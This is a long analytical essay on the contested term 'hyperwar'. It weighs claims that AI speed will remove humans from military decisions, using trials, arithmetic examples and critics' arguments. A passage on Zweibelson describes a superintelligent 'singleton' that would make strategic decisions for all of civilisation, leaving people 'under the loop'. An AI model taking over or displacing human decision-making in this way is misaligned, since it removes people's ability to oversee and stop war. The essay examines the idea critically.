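Allen and Husain are unclear about which level of war they mean. At the tactical level, they expect the decision loop to shrink to fractions of a second. But at the operational and strategic levels, they describe commanders who use AI to understand the situation much sooner and direct swarms accordingly. These commanders still make decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the first of the four changes, in which machines supply strategic decisions without limit. Their text partly describes a war with automated battles and human strategy, and partly one with automated strategy.

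"Almost entirely absent" is also hard to measure. Suppose that in the 2027 battle the drones make 10,000 choices and people make two, the captain's decision to launch and the weapons officer's order to fire. People then made about 0.02 per cent of the decisions, which surely counts as almost none. But the drones would have made no choices if the captain had not launched them. The count also depends on what qualifies as a decision. If each small correction of aim does, then even a single burst from a Phalanx gun, which navies have used for decades, would count as hyperwar.

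Allen and Husain use the words "as a consequence" to describe speed as a result of removing people from decisions, but they also present it as part of what makes hyperwar unique. Software at a headquarters might find targets and draft plans so quickly that officers approve a strike every few seconds. That would be hyperwar if speed defines the term, but not if the absence of human decisions does.

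"Near-instant" also needs a limit, because part of the loop takes place in the physical world. A missile flying at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, takes 44 seconds to cover 30 kilometres, however fast the software that launched it. The 2027 battle lasts for minutes, although the cyber defence works in microseconds. The condition makes most sense if it covers only the time between detecting something and responding to it, not the wait to see whether the response worked.

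### The authors' interests

Husain was the founder and chief executive of SparkCognition, which sold AI to military and industrial customers, and Allen sat on its board. Both men disclosed these positions in the notes at the end of the article.

SparkCognition also published the book that followed, *Hyperwar: Conflict and Competition in the AI Century*, through SparkCognition Press, and launched it at its own conference in November 2018. SparkCognition (2018) lists eight contributors, five of whom worked for the company or sat on its board. The other three, including former Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work, were at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The center's chief executive, Victoria Nuland, recommended the book to "all humans seeking to be 'in the loop or on the loop'", which suggests she did not think humans' absence from the loop was settled.

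Husain's PRISM article ends with advice to the Pentagon that would have suited a company like his. He wants it to offer start-ups larger rewards (he says $50,000 is no incentive), buy autonomy from "younger, innovative companies" when it upgrades existing weapons, introduce successful experiments to troops early, and fund small firms directly instead of through the big contractors. In an article listed in Defense One's *Author Archive*, he and August Cole, a novelist who worked for SparkCognition, also argue that the Pentagon's most essential suppliers will be those that master robotics and AI.

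Husain's financial interest in AI doesn't show that he is wrong, since anyone who believes that AI will transform war has good reason to found an AI company. His interest matters most where readers have to take his word. In PRISM, he cites SparkCognition's own work on automated take-off decisions and air combat as a reason to think that "AI eventually wins", but gives no figures. Readers can rely less on his word for the definition of hyperwar, because they can compare it with an actual war.

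### Later versions

In the article, the decision loop is fast because people have been removed from it. By August 2017, Husain was reversing the cause, telling Fifth Domain that the loop would become so tight that keeping people in it would be almost impossible "in most places". The two claims are compatible, and each process could reinforce the other. But he also gave people a larger role than the definition suggests. Commanders would still supply the intent, people would choose whether to start a war, and pulling the trigger might still require a person in the loop for the foreseeable future, particularly in small conflicts and in peacetime. He wanted a careful balance, because too little human control too soon would threaten safety and too much would leave a force slower than its enemy.

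A year later, in a second article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Allen and Husain wrote that hyperwar emerges from speed and is not defined by autonomous weapons alone. They attributed the speed in almost equal parts to AI that analyses intelligence and AI that supports commanders' decisions. Hyperwar could therefore occur even when people still control some of the weapons. By this definition, the headquarters that approves a strike every few seconds is fighting a hyperwar, and the first of the three conditions largely no longer applies.

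In Defense One's *A Great Change is Coming* (2020), Husain described hyperwar as "conflict and competition" so automated that it would collapse the decision loop, "eventually minimizing human control over most decisions". He used the same words in PRISM, and both times presented them as what he and Allen had originally written. This wording is looser than the 2017 definition. "Most decisions" is weaker than "almost entirely absent", "eventually" allows for people to remain in control for a while, and "competition" can include rivalry short of war.

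Allen defined hyperwar even more loosely in a talk in December 2021. According to the summary, Allen and Hussein (2021), *AI Will Change War* (which misspells Husain's name), he defined it as the acceleration of conflict through new technologies. Taken literally, that would include the nineteenth-century wars that railways and telegraphs sped up, though he may have said more in the talk itself. The summary is also confusing because it presents a decision loop that shrinks to zero both as a feature of hyperwar and as something a fast attacker does to an enemy on the way to moral collapse.

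As the definition loosened, Husain grew more confident that hyperwar had arrived. In PRISM he claimed that most of the scenarios in the 2018 book had "already come to pass". His examples include the attack on a Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq and China's conversion of old J-6 and J-7 fighters into drones. The conversions were hardly a successful forecast, because he and Allen had written in August 2018, three months before the book came out, that China had been converting the fighters for years. He also lists Turkish TB2 drones as a sign that "the future is autonomous", though he says pilots hundreds of miles away controlled them.

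Husain goes further in *Hyperwar Ascendant*, an undated Lifeboat Foundation repost, writing that militaries around the world seem to accept hyperwar as "a de facto reality" and that the decision loop is collapsing. His leading example is Replicator, a Pentagon programme that aimed to produce thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Thousands of drones could help meet the condition of concurrency, but a production target doesn't show how many decisions people will still make when the drones are in use.

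## How hyperwar differs from similar terms

Several other labels would fit Replicator's thousands of cheap drones at least as well as hyperwar. Military writers also use the terms algorithmic warfare, mosaic warfare, intelligentised warfare and the battlefield singularity. All four involve AI, but only the last includes the prediction that people will fall behind.

### Four neighbouring terms

*Algorithmic warfare* was in official use three months before Allen and Husain's article. In April 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, signed a memo that set up an "Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team", better known as Project Maven. The memo does not define the phrase. Work wanted the team to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch, starting with footage from the campaign against Islamic State. The phrase now covers far more than video. The Atlantic Council,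 a Washington think tank, uses it in a report on how military AI might affect NATO. In one of the report's scenarios, AI transforms war, but armed forces do not have to change their rules of engagement dramatically. Algorithmic warfare therefore need not meet any of the three conditions, and the term applies even when analysts spend a week on images that software has sorted for them.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began promoting *mosaic warfare* in 2017. A traditional force resembles a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece fits one place and a lost piece leaves a hole. DARPA wanted a force more like a mosaic, with many small, cheap tiles that a commander can rearrange. Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Harrison Schramm developed the idea in *Mosaic Warfare*, a 2020 study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, another Washington think tank. They sum up the arrangement as human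 command and machine control. If a commander wants an enemy radar destroyed by noon, for example, software checks which units are within reach and in contact, then proposes a decoy drone, a jammer on a nearby ship and a missile from a truck. The commander accepts. If the enemy then sinks the ship, the software looks for another jammer. This is highly concurrent and should be faster than the enemy's planning, but a person sets the task and chooses among the options. Mosaic warfare is also a way to organise one's own force, whereas hyperwar describes how a war is fought.

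*Intelligentised warfare* is the Chinese armed forces' name for the stage of war they expect to follow mechanised war and then "informationised" war, which depends on networks and precise information. China's 2019 defence white paper says that war is evolving towards the informationised form and that intelligent warfare is on the horizon. It mentions AI, quantum information, big data and cloud computing, but doesn't say who will make the decisions. Chinese officers have disagreed about this. The American analyst Elsa Kania surveyed their writing in *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security. Liu Guozhi, a general in charge of military science and technology, expected a combination of human and machine intelligence to work best, while others expected machines to outpace people.

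One of them was Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's command college, who wrote in 2016 of a *battlefield singularity*, the point at which human thinking can no longer keep pace with combat. This is the closest of the four to hyperwar, but either can occur without the other, because the singularity depends on what people are able to do and the first condition of hyperwar on what they actually do. An officer who approves a strike every two seconds, with no idea what any of them will hit, has passed the singularity but is formally still in the loop. People are out of the loop when the slow uncrewed submarine hunts alone, although they could easily have kept up.

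| Term | Human decisions absent? | Responses near-instant? | Many coordinated actions at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic warfare | No | Not required | Not required |
| Mosaic warfare | No, a person commands | Not required, but faster than the enemy | Yes |
| Intelligentised warfare | Disputed among Chinese officers | Expected | Expected |
| Battlefield singularity | A likely result, but not part of the idea | Too fast for people to follow | Likely, but not required |

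### NATO circles and the German army

The meaning of "hyperwar" began to change within months, and Allen was involved in the change. He led a project on the future of NATO for GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, and its final report went to NATO's secretary general in November 2017. *One Alliance* (Lindley-French, Brzezinski and colleagues, 2017) places "hyper war" at the top of a scale of conflict, with hybrid war (disinformation, sabotage and other pressure short of open fighting) at the bottom. It defines hyper war as war at such a level of "strategy, technology and destruction" that its effects would be worse than those of the Second World War. By that standard, a long nuclear war run entirely by people might be a hyperwar, while a ten-minute battle between two robot fleets over an empty stretch of ocean would not.

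The GLOBSEC report keeps the element of speed, predicting that the time from decision to action will shrink from days and hours to minutes and seconds, or less. But the sentence after its definition states that humans "must remain at the centre of decision-making", whereas four months earlier Allen had defined hyperwar by their near-absence. He may not have chosen the report's words, since Julian Lindley-French, a British strategist, was its lead writer. Someone can also predict that people will vanish from decisions and insist that they should not. But the report makes this demand of NATO's own future forces while recommending a "Hyper War Centre of Excellence" to prepare them. The word has changed its meaning if those forces can fight a hyperwar with people at the centre of decision-making.

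A companion paper, which Allen and Lindley-French wrote with a retired American general and a retired British admiral, presents two fictional versions of a "Second Battle of North Cape" in 2025. Lindley-French (2017) summarises them in *Future War NATO*. In one, Russian forces defeat a NATO naval task force because the allies did not invest in AI, quantum computing and drone swarms; in the other, the task force defends itself successfully. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between the two destroyers in *Proceedings*, in that the fleets differ in their equipment. Lindley-French also recommended the paper to Canadian MPs in testimony that was mostly about deterring Russia. He called hybrid, cyber and hyper warfare parts of "a new escalation ladder" and warned that weak conventional forces could lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons (openparliament.ca).

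"Hyperwar", a chapter published by Oxford University Press, addresses the same concern. According to its abstract, Europe may face a "digital Dreadnought moment", a reference to the British battleship of 1906 that made older battleships obsolete. The chapter proposes a form of deterrence that spans conventional, digital and nuclear forces. The abstract does not mention people leaving the decision loop.

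The trade press simplified the idea further. MeriTalk (2018), an American news site on government technology, reduced hyperwar to speed, describing it as a "fast-paced clash" that AI accelerates. It also called the GLOBSEC document NATO's own risk report, although a think tank wrote it and NATO had not adopted it.

By July 2019 the term had reached the German army. The German Army Concepts and Capabilities Development Centre's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Land Forces* (2019) describes an approach that combines ordinary combat with waves of cyber attacks and large swarms of automated and autonomous systems, and says that NATO is discussing it under the name "hyperwar". In the fictional example that opens the paper, a battalion defends an electrical transformer station against drones, supported by a drone company with four platoons of 5,000 drones each. Some drones watch, some jam, some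 intercept hostile drones, and others carry small munitions. The battalion's commander orders part of one swarm to form a barrier. When enemy vehicles drive into it, several hundred drones attack their sensors within seconds and mark the vehicles for other weapons.

The centre argues that people cannot assign weapons to targets fast enough in the most intense phases, so AI will have to do so in fractions of a second. Commanders "will no longer select individual targets" and will instead release weapons for a particular area and period, which the paper calls a space-time window. By the definitions used so far, Fuchs is in the loop when she opens the window but may be out of the loop for each attack inside it. How much she has decided depends on the window. She has come close to choosing the targets herself if it covers one road for five minutes and she knows that only enemy vehicles are on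 it, but she has chosen very little if it covers a town for two days.

The German paper also holds that people must always keep authority over life and death, and it rejects lethal autonomous weapons on military as well as legal grounds. It can do so partly because it defines them narrowly. Its definition leaves out any weapon whose operator can override it at all times, and weapons meant mainly for use against objects such as tanks and aircraft, even though attacks on these can kill their crews. Under the Pentagon's directive, a swarm that chose and attacked tanks after its release would be an autonomous weapon system.

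The German paper's use of the word is the closest of the later uses to tactical hyperwar in the 2017 sense, because it combines speed with concurrency and removes people from the choice of targets. However, the paper leaves people in command and predicts that jamming will push decisions forward to officers near the fighting, who would have seconds to make them. As it states, the paper does not represent German government policy. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, considers such papers from the army centre outdated on autonomous weapons, and the defence ministry has since issued its own AI concept, BMVg (2026), in force since 9 April. German military academics still use the word. Bussmann (2026), in *Hyperwar and the dehumanisation of war*, discussed the ethics of hyperwar at a workshop on AI in defence.

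### Scharre and Kasapoğlu

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, is often linked to the term because of an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which the website Big Think published under the headline "'Hyperwar': How AI could cause wars to spiral out of control". Big Think's summary credits Scharre with a different term, a "singularity" in warfare, in which AI changes battle tactics so much that people cannot keep up. In this account, speed and complexity lead to the loss of human control. A passage quoted by the Center for a New American Security describes more modest changes, which people could plan. Scharre expects AI to make battle faster, more transparent and more lethal, and expects armies to rely more on camouflage, deception and decoys because it will be harder to hide. The warning that accidents in a "state of 'hyperwar'" might bring devastation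 before anyone could intervene appears in Big Think's picture caption and may not be Scharre's.

In *Hyperwar, artificial intelligence, and Homo sapiens* (2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, Hudson Institute defence analyst Can Kasapoğlu starts from the original definition of hyperwar and looks for signs of such a war in Ukraine. He calls Ukraine a laboratory for elements of the coming hyperwars. Ukrainian forces use software to recognise targets in satellite images, and the country's intelligence services use neural networks to search social media for Russian soldiers and weapons. Arms makers have reportedly retrained publicly available AI models on data from the war to improve drones.

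These are good examples of algorithmic warfare. Software observes and orients in each of them, but none shows that people have stopped deciding. Kasapoğlu's own account suggests that people still decide. He writes that drone warfare has produced "a new warrior class" of human operators with very high kill rates, but no autonomous killer robots. He says American and Turkish robotic systems have reached the "human-in-the-loop level", and he expects fighting without a human in the loop only in the coming decades. So he defines hyperwar by the absence of people, but most of his evidence is about AI in war generally.

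He also calls the growth of data and robots the "very basis" of hyperwar, noting that the world produced 4.4 zettabytes of data in 2013 and would produce about 180 in 2025. (A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes.) But these figures cover all the world's data, not just military data, and an army with more data than it could handle might just as well hire more analysts as automate their work. The growth in data shows why people want automation, but it is little evidence of how much they have adopted.

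### When machines shape the strategy too

Everything described so far is tactical hyperwar, in which people still decide what the war is for. The captain of the fictional USS *Infinity* and Lieutenant Colonel Fuchs hand an engagement over to machines, but their governments choose the enemy and the aims, and can call a halt. In strategic hyperwar, machines would also shape the aims and plans, and people would no longer understand the war their own side was fighting.

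The military theorist Ben Zweibelson explores this version in two articles. The title of *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound to a fast computer like the slow calls of whales. Zweibelson renames one of the usual three positions, describing a person out of the loop as *behind* it, trailing a system that has already acted. He also adds a fourth position, *under* the loop, where people take no part because a far more intelligent machine, or a drastically enhanced human, makes the important decisions for everyone.

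In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) calls such a ruler a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single authority that makes the highest-level decisions for the whole of civilisation. Zweibelson imagines machines that could devise strategies, conduct diplomacy and run defence departments better than the most intelligent person. He argues that every theory of war so far has come from human minds, so a different kind of mind might produce different theories. If some of these were beyond human understanding, people could not usefully take part in decisions based on them, even if the machines allowed it.

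The last step is weaker than the others. People can often follow ideas they could not have come up with, such as mathematical proofs, and officers do not need to match a planner's intelligence to ask what it predicts will happen on a given day. Zweibelson's dates are also very rough. He puts the arrival of superintelligent machines or enhanced humans at about 2075 to 2100, based on survey results in Bostrom's 2014 book, but allows that the worst case could be half a century or several centuries away. He reminds sceptics that in 1903, weeks before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* predicted that flying machines might take ten million years. The warning against confidence is fair, but it also applies to his own forecasts.

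A less dramatic part of Zweibelson's argument doesn't depend on a singleton. He sorts people by whether they are willing to work with a machine and whether they are "witting", meaning that they understand what they and the machine are doing together. If the machine keeps winning, people have every reason to stay willing, but as it improves they can become unwitting without losing their authority. Suppose a defence ministry's software drafts hundreds of campaign plans and shows ministers the three it scores highest. One of the discarded plans was to offer talks, which scored badly because the software had learned to rate plans by territory held after 30 days. The ministers debate the three plans for a week and choose one. They are in the loop by every usual test, and the war isn't fast, but the software settled the most important strategic question when it discarded the plan to offer talks.

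Leaders have often failed to understand their wars, but in the strategic version they would not understand even their own side's plan, and so might not know when to stop. They could still order a ceasefire, but they would depend on the software to judge whether it was a good idea. In 1991, Saddam Hussein took weeks to grasp what the enemy's bombing was doing to him, but his generals could at least have explained Iraq's own plans.

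The three conditions fit the strategic version poorly. Allen and Husain's condition that machines supply unlimited strategic decisions partly fits it, but their other two, speed and concurrency, describe battles. People could have less control over a slow war with few weapons than over a ten-minute swarm attack that stays within limits they understand.

### What the broad meaning hides

If any military use of AI counts as hyperwar, then hyperwar arrived years ago, and nobody can say what would count against the prediction. The term would cover software that schedules truck repairs; Maven's video analysis, in which people make nearly all of the decisions; the German swarm, in which they make a few large ones; and Zweibelson's singleton, in which they make none.

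The broad meaning also makes a bad argument easy to miss. A writer can show that armies use AI to read satellite images, call this hyperwar, and conclude that human decision-making is disappearing. But this use of AI is hyperwar only in the broad sense, so it doesn't support a conclusion that depends on the narrow one. The mistake is attractive to anyone selling autonomous systems because it implies that people have already been replaced and that buyers need only decide how quickly to catch up. Critics of the technology can make the same mistake if they treat every targeting program as proof that machines have taken over.

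It would also be a mistake to dismiss hyperwar as hype just because officers still approve the strikes. An officer might approve a target every few seconds, or authorize attacks on a town over a two-day period. An adequate description of either case includes which decisions the officer made, how long they took, and how many attacks followed from each.

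## The argument that speed will force people out of the loop

An officer who approves a strike every few seconds is still making decisions, but many writers on hyperwar think that competition between armed forces will eventually remove her, whether or not anyone wants it to. They seldom set out their reasoning in full. It needs four premises:

1. The side with the faster decision loop wins.
2. People are the slowest part of the loop.
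3. Machines can decide well enough to replace them.
4. States that keep people in the loop will lose to rivals that do not, so no state will keep them in.

If all four premises are true, people will end up out of the loop. Some of the premises are stronger than the argument requires. For example, people don't have to be the slowest part, as long as removing them saves enough time to change who wins. Machines can also make more mistakes than people if their speed makes up for it. But the conclusion is vague about which loop people will leave, so it could be true of firing a ship's gun without being true of a government's decision about whether to retaliate.

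### Does the faster side win?

Husain expects the side with AI to act so quickly that an enemy with a slower loop can no longer respond. Owen, in *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter*, finds a grander version of this claim in the French theorist Paul Virilio, who thought that power belongs to whoever gets fastest from identifying a target to destroying it. (Owen, a former British intelligence officer, thinks the race is not worth the risk.)

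People on both sides of the question can cite Boyd, who invented the OODA loop. In his briefing "Patterns of Conflict", he told his audience to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries", which supports reading him as a theorist of speed. But he added that it would be better still to get inside the enemy's loop, so that the enemy keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, uses Boyd's emphasis on orientation to argue against plans to automate command. In Johnson's view, a machine gains little by running through the loop quickly if it doesn't understand the wider situation.

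The side with the faster decision loop can still lose to a feint. For example, Red's software might respond to any approaching landing craft within two seconds, while Blue's staff needs ten minutes to decide anything. If Blue sends empty landing craft towards a northern beach, Red's missiles and reserves immediately turn north, and Blue lands in the south. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes this kind of contest in general terms and concludes that Boyd would have said the deceiver had the quicker loop, because the deceiver controlled the pace and shape of events.

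This saves Boyd's claim that the quicker loop wins, but only by making it true by definition, because whoever controls events counts as having the quicker loop. That gives no reason to replace a slow staff with fast software. The premise supports the argument only if "faster" means taking less time, and the feint is a counterexample to that. Defenders of the premise can reply that Red's software would also detect its mistake sooner and send the reserves back. That is possible, but the software could not recall missiles already fired at empty boats. Speed is most clearly decisive when both sides understand the situation about equally well, as when a ship and a missile are closing on each other in open water.

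Amos Fox, a retired US Army officer, doubts that the advantage carries over from single engagements to whole wars. In *Obstructive Warfare* (2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, he points out that the US Army made the same promise in 2001, when it planned to see first, understand first, act first and finish decisively. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then turned into insurgencies that quick, precise strikes could not end. Fox blames uncooperative populations, other armed groups, and what soldiers call fog and friction, the uncertainty of war and the many small difficulties that slow everything down.

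Fox thinks fast strikes from a distance suit one kind of target, forces that bunch together in the open and move along predictable routes. Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian columns of this kind in early 2022. By that summer the front was close to a stalemate, and long-range rockets went on killing exposed troops without changing the outcome of campaigns. Fox expects faster kill chains to make wars longer, because troops who know an enemy can hit them soon after seeing them will move into trenches, bunkers and cities. They are hard to dislodge from these positions, and in cities they are surrounded by civilians. The attacker may also run out of munitions, because factories cannot make them as fast as the kill chain uses them.

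Fox still takes tempo seriously. His proposal, obstructive warfare, is to attack the enemy's data and speed as well as its troops, so that its headquarters spends its time working out which reports are true. Speed matters only relative to the enemy's, so a side can catch up by slowing the enemy down. If Red's decision loop takes five minutes and Blue's takes ten, Blue can feed Red enough false contacts to double the length of Red's loop, without taking any officers out of its own. The best objection to Fox is that obstruction might also become a race between machines, since he wants mobile autonomous systems to carry out much of it. His evidence also comes from land war. Ships cannot dig in as troops can, and in air and naval battles the faster side may well destroy forces that the loser cannot replace before the war ends.

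### Are people the slowest part?

Missile defence is the best example for those who say yes. The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile is quite close. Radar waves bend slightly downwards, so engineers estimate the distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see its target as

4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂),

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. With a radar 20 metres up and a missile flying at 5 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or 27.6 kilometres (about 28). At 850 metres per second, roughly two and a half times the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 32 seconds.

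If the ship's interceptors average 1,000 metres per second, one launched five seconds after the radar detects the missile will meet it 12.6 kilometres from the ship, and a miss leaves 15 seconds to try again. If an officer spends another 15 seconds deciding, the interceptor will meet the missile less than 6 kilometres out, and a miss leaves under 7 seconds, which is probably too little time for a second shot.

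Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini describe the shortage of time in nuclear early warning as inherent, but the ship's 32 seconds depend partly on where the navy puts its radar. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres up could detect the same missile from about 235 kilometres, which leaves more than four and a half minutes. And if the captain switches the defences to automatic beforehand, people are out of the loop only for the firing of the gun.

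The calculation is different for a strike on land. If 60 minutes pass between the first sighting of a target and the explosion, and officers spend 20 of them deciding, then removing the decision time would cut the cycle to 40 minutes, making it 1.5 times as fast. The other 40 minutes are spent confirming what the target is, bringing a weapon within range and waiting for it to arrive, so an army that wants a faster cycle might do better to move its launchers closer. In general, if decisions take up a share *p* of the cycle, removing them speeds it up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*). Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

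But automation elsewhere in the cycle changes this result. If machines cut the other 40 minutes to 10, the whole cycle lasts 30 minutes and the officers account for two-thirds of it. Removing them would then make the cycle three times as fast. So even if people are not the slowest part today, they may become so as everything around them speeds up. This is the strongest version of the premise, and Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College defend one close to it.

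In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras (2024) challenge the official American view that people working with AI will outperform either alone. They argue that even if people and machines have different strengths, a team can do worse than its members would alone when one of them cannot keep up. The title refers to an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they eat the ones they can't wrap or stuff them into their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to run faster.

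Hill and Gerras expect a headquarters to deteriorate in the same way. Sensors and drones create more decisions, and more complicated ones. When a backlog forms, the officers improvise to clear it. They might bundle many recommendations into one approval, so that nobody looks at each target. They might accept whatever the software recommends, like the Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target from a program called Lavender. Or they might change the settings without permission, for example by marking urgent decisions as routine or letting the software handle more cases alone. Each shortcut keeps a person formally in the loop while the software makes the decision, and each can disrupt other parts of a tightly connected system in unplanned ways.

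This account of how control could become a pretence is persuasive, but it is a weaker case for removing people, because it assumes that the rate at which targets arrive is fixed. An enemy who fires 50 missiles sets the pace for the defenders, but a headquarters choosing which buildings to bomb next week usually sets its own. It can have the software propose fewer targets, or it can add staff. If software finds 30 targets an hour and a team needs 20 minutes to examine each, one team can handle three an hour and ten teams can keep up. Adding teams would deal with a backlog, but it would not help the ship, because each target would still take 20 minutes to examine.

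Some of the delay also has little to do with how fast people think. Edwards (2026) reports in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* that American air battle managers have no authority to carry out space or cyber operations and can only prepare the information for people who have it. A government could shorten this delay by delegating the authority to another person.

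### Can machines decide well enough?

Whether speed will force people out of the loop depends on which part of a decision is involved. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide decisions into four parts. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, lists them as follows: data about the situation, a prediction that interprets the data, a judgement about what to do given one's goals and values, and an action. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning has made prediction easy, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable.

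For example, a ship's software might estimate a 70 per cent probability that a radar contact is a missile and a 30 per cent probability that it is a friendly aircraft. If the captain thinks shooting down the aircraft would be as bad as letting a missile through, he should fire whenever the probability of a missile is above 50 per cent. If he thinks it would be four times as bad, the expected harm is 4(1 − *p*) if he fires and *p* if he holds fire, where *p* is the probability of a missile, so he should fire only when *p* is above 80 per cent. The same prediction therefore leads him to fire in the first case and hold fire in the second, and better radar would not settle which ratio he should use.

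He could give the software his ratio beforehand. This works when the same choice recurs in similar circumstances. It works badly when something happens that he had not considered when he picked the number, such as a ceasefire that began an hour ago or a report that the aircraft is full of refugees.

Goldfarb and Lindsay think full automation suits tasks where the data are good and the judgement is clear. Shooting down a missile with a gun may well be one of these. When the data are good but the judgement is hard, as in deciding whether to strike a launcher parked beside a hospital, they favour people and machines working together. They worry most about tasks where the judgement is clear but the data are poor, such as hunting for disguised trucks, because armies will be tempted to automate these too early. When the data are poor and the judgement is hard, people have to decide.

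Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI makes people more important in war. This is only a limited objection to hyperwar, because the engineers who choose the data and the officers who set the ratios could matter a great deal and still be out of the loop when the weapon fires. Their stronger objection to Husain's picture is that if machines depend on data and judgement, enemies will attack both. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect uncertainty, organisational friction and constant controversy rather than quick robotic victories.

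Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, two international relations scholars based in Britain, reject AI command altogether in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023). They argue that commanders need abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling fact to the explanation that best accounts for it. Machine learning relies on induction, which is reasoning from many past cases to the next one. If an enemy brigade's radios fall silent, and silence came before a retreat in nine of the last ten cases, induction points to a retreat. A commander might notice that the brigade is still bringing up ammunition and guess that it is hiding preparations for an attack, even though it has never done this before. Hunter and Bowen hold that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction, and that this limits AI in tactical command as well as strategy.

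The distinction is real, but how a system learned does not determine how it can reason afterwards. Language models learn from existing text, yet they can propose explanations for cases the text never described. This ability was much less familiar when Hunter and Bowen finished their article in mid-2023. Whether the explanations are good enough to rely on when commanding troops is an empirical question. An article in Military Strategy Magazine expresses doubt that language models are suited to operational and strategic planning in the near term, partly on the basis of recent experiments at the US Army War College.

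Hunter and Bowen seem right to distrust evidence from games. They cite the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine, who in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by exploiting a flaw that another program had found. His result weakens the case for treating victory at Go as a step towards victory in war, because an enemy would put far more effort into finding such flaws than a hobbyist can.

Gerras and Hill take the opposite view, that military AI will surpass the intuition of even the most experienced commanders. In *Beyond Belief*, the last article in their series, Hill and Gerras (2024) sensibly propose that rigorous tests should replace speculation and that AI should have to beat the best human experts in tough simulated battles. But they are already "confident" that AI faces no inherent limits. Before accepting that it cannot beat the best people, they would probably require decades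 of failure and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, so hardly any test result could change their minds for now.

### Dogfights and planning trials

The best-known test is DARPA's AlphaDogfight of August 2020. Eight teams wrote software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close combat with guns only. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced air force pilot in a simulator, winning all five rounds (Husain mistakenly gives the score as 5–1). The program had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, which no real radar provides, and it took head-on shots that safety rules forbid in training because of the collision risk. Hunter and Bowen report that Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt the trial's value as evidence because a simpler threat fooled software that had adapted to complicated ones.

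DARPA and the US Air Force then moved from simulators to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots in the X-62A could take over, which kept a person on the loop, but they did not need to do so during the dogfights. The two organisations did not say who won. The flights are good evidence that software can handle a real fighter at close quarters without breaking safety rules, which is harder than winning in a simulator. They provide no evidence that software can choose whom to shoot at, because everybody involved knew which aircraft was the opponent.

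Air combat manoeuvring suits machines because the goal is clear and the physics is well understood. Planning a battle should be harder, and the US Air Force has tested it since 2025 in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first trial, in which military operators and software developers spent two weeks in Las Vegas in April 2025 building prototype tools.

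In the second trial, later that year, teams watched people work without help from machines, then designed and tested software to assist them, according to MeriTalk. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Department of War says the software was about as accurate as people after two weeks of development, and that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90.

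"Would have" is a forecast, since nobody had yet tried the fix in the trial. The number of solutions also has a drawback. With about 300 per problem, an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to get through the list, so she will rely on the software's ranking. Collins (2026) says in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that the systems ranked each recommendation by the situation and the commander's intent.

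In the third trial, seven teams, six from industry and one from the air force, worked with American, Canadian and British operators on complete courses of action, such as how a bomber should approach a target and which tankers, jammers and cyber attacks should support it. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account, says that machines produced plans in under a minute and the best of them reached 97 per cent "viability and tactical validity". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable.

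These figures support the claim that machines can plan well enough, but less strongly than they first seem to. They are initial results from the service that is developing the system, and they compare the best machine with typical human performance. A plan that judges consider viable has also not yet been tested against an enemy who is trying to wreck it. It would also be useful to know whether people, who managed only 48 per cent, would do better with more time or a better briefing.

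The trials also undercut the case for removing people. If the officers in the 60-minute strike described earlier spent 19 of their 20 minutes drawing up a plan and one minute approving it, software that plans in one minute would cut the cycle to 42 minutes. An officer would still approve the strike, and the cycle would be 1.43 times as fast. Removing the officers entirely would make it at most 1.5 times as fast, so most of the gain comes from decision support. This would no longer hold if the rest of the cycle shrank to a few minutes, or if approval took the 30 minutes that a difficult target deserves.

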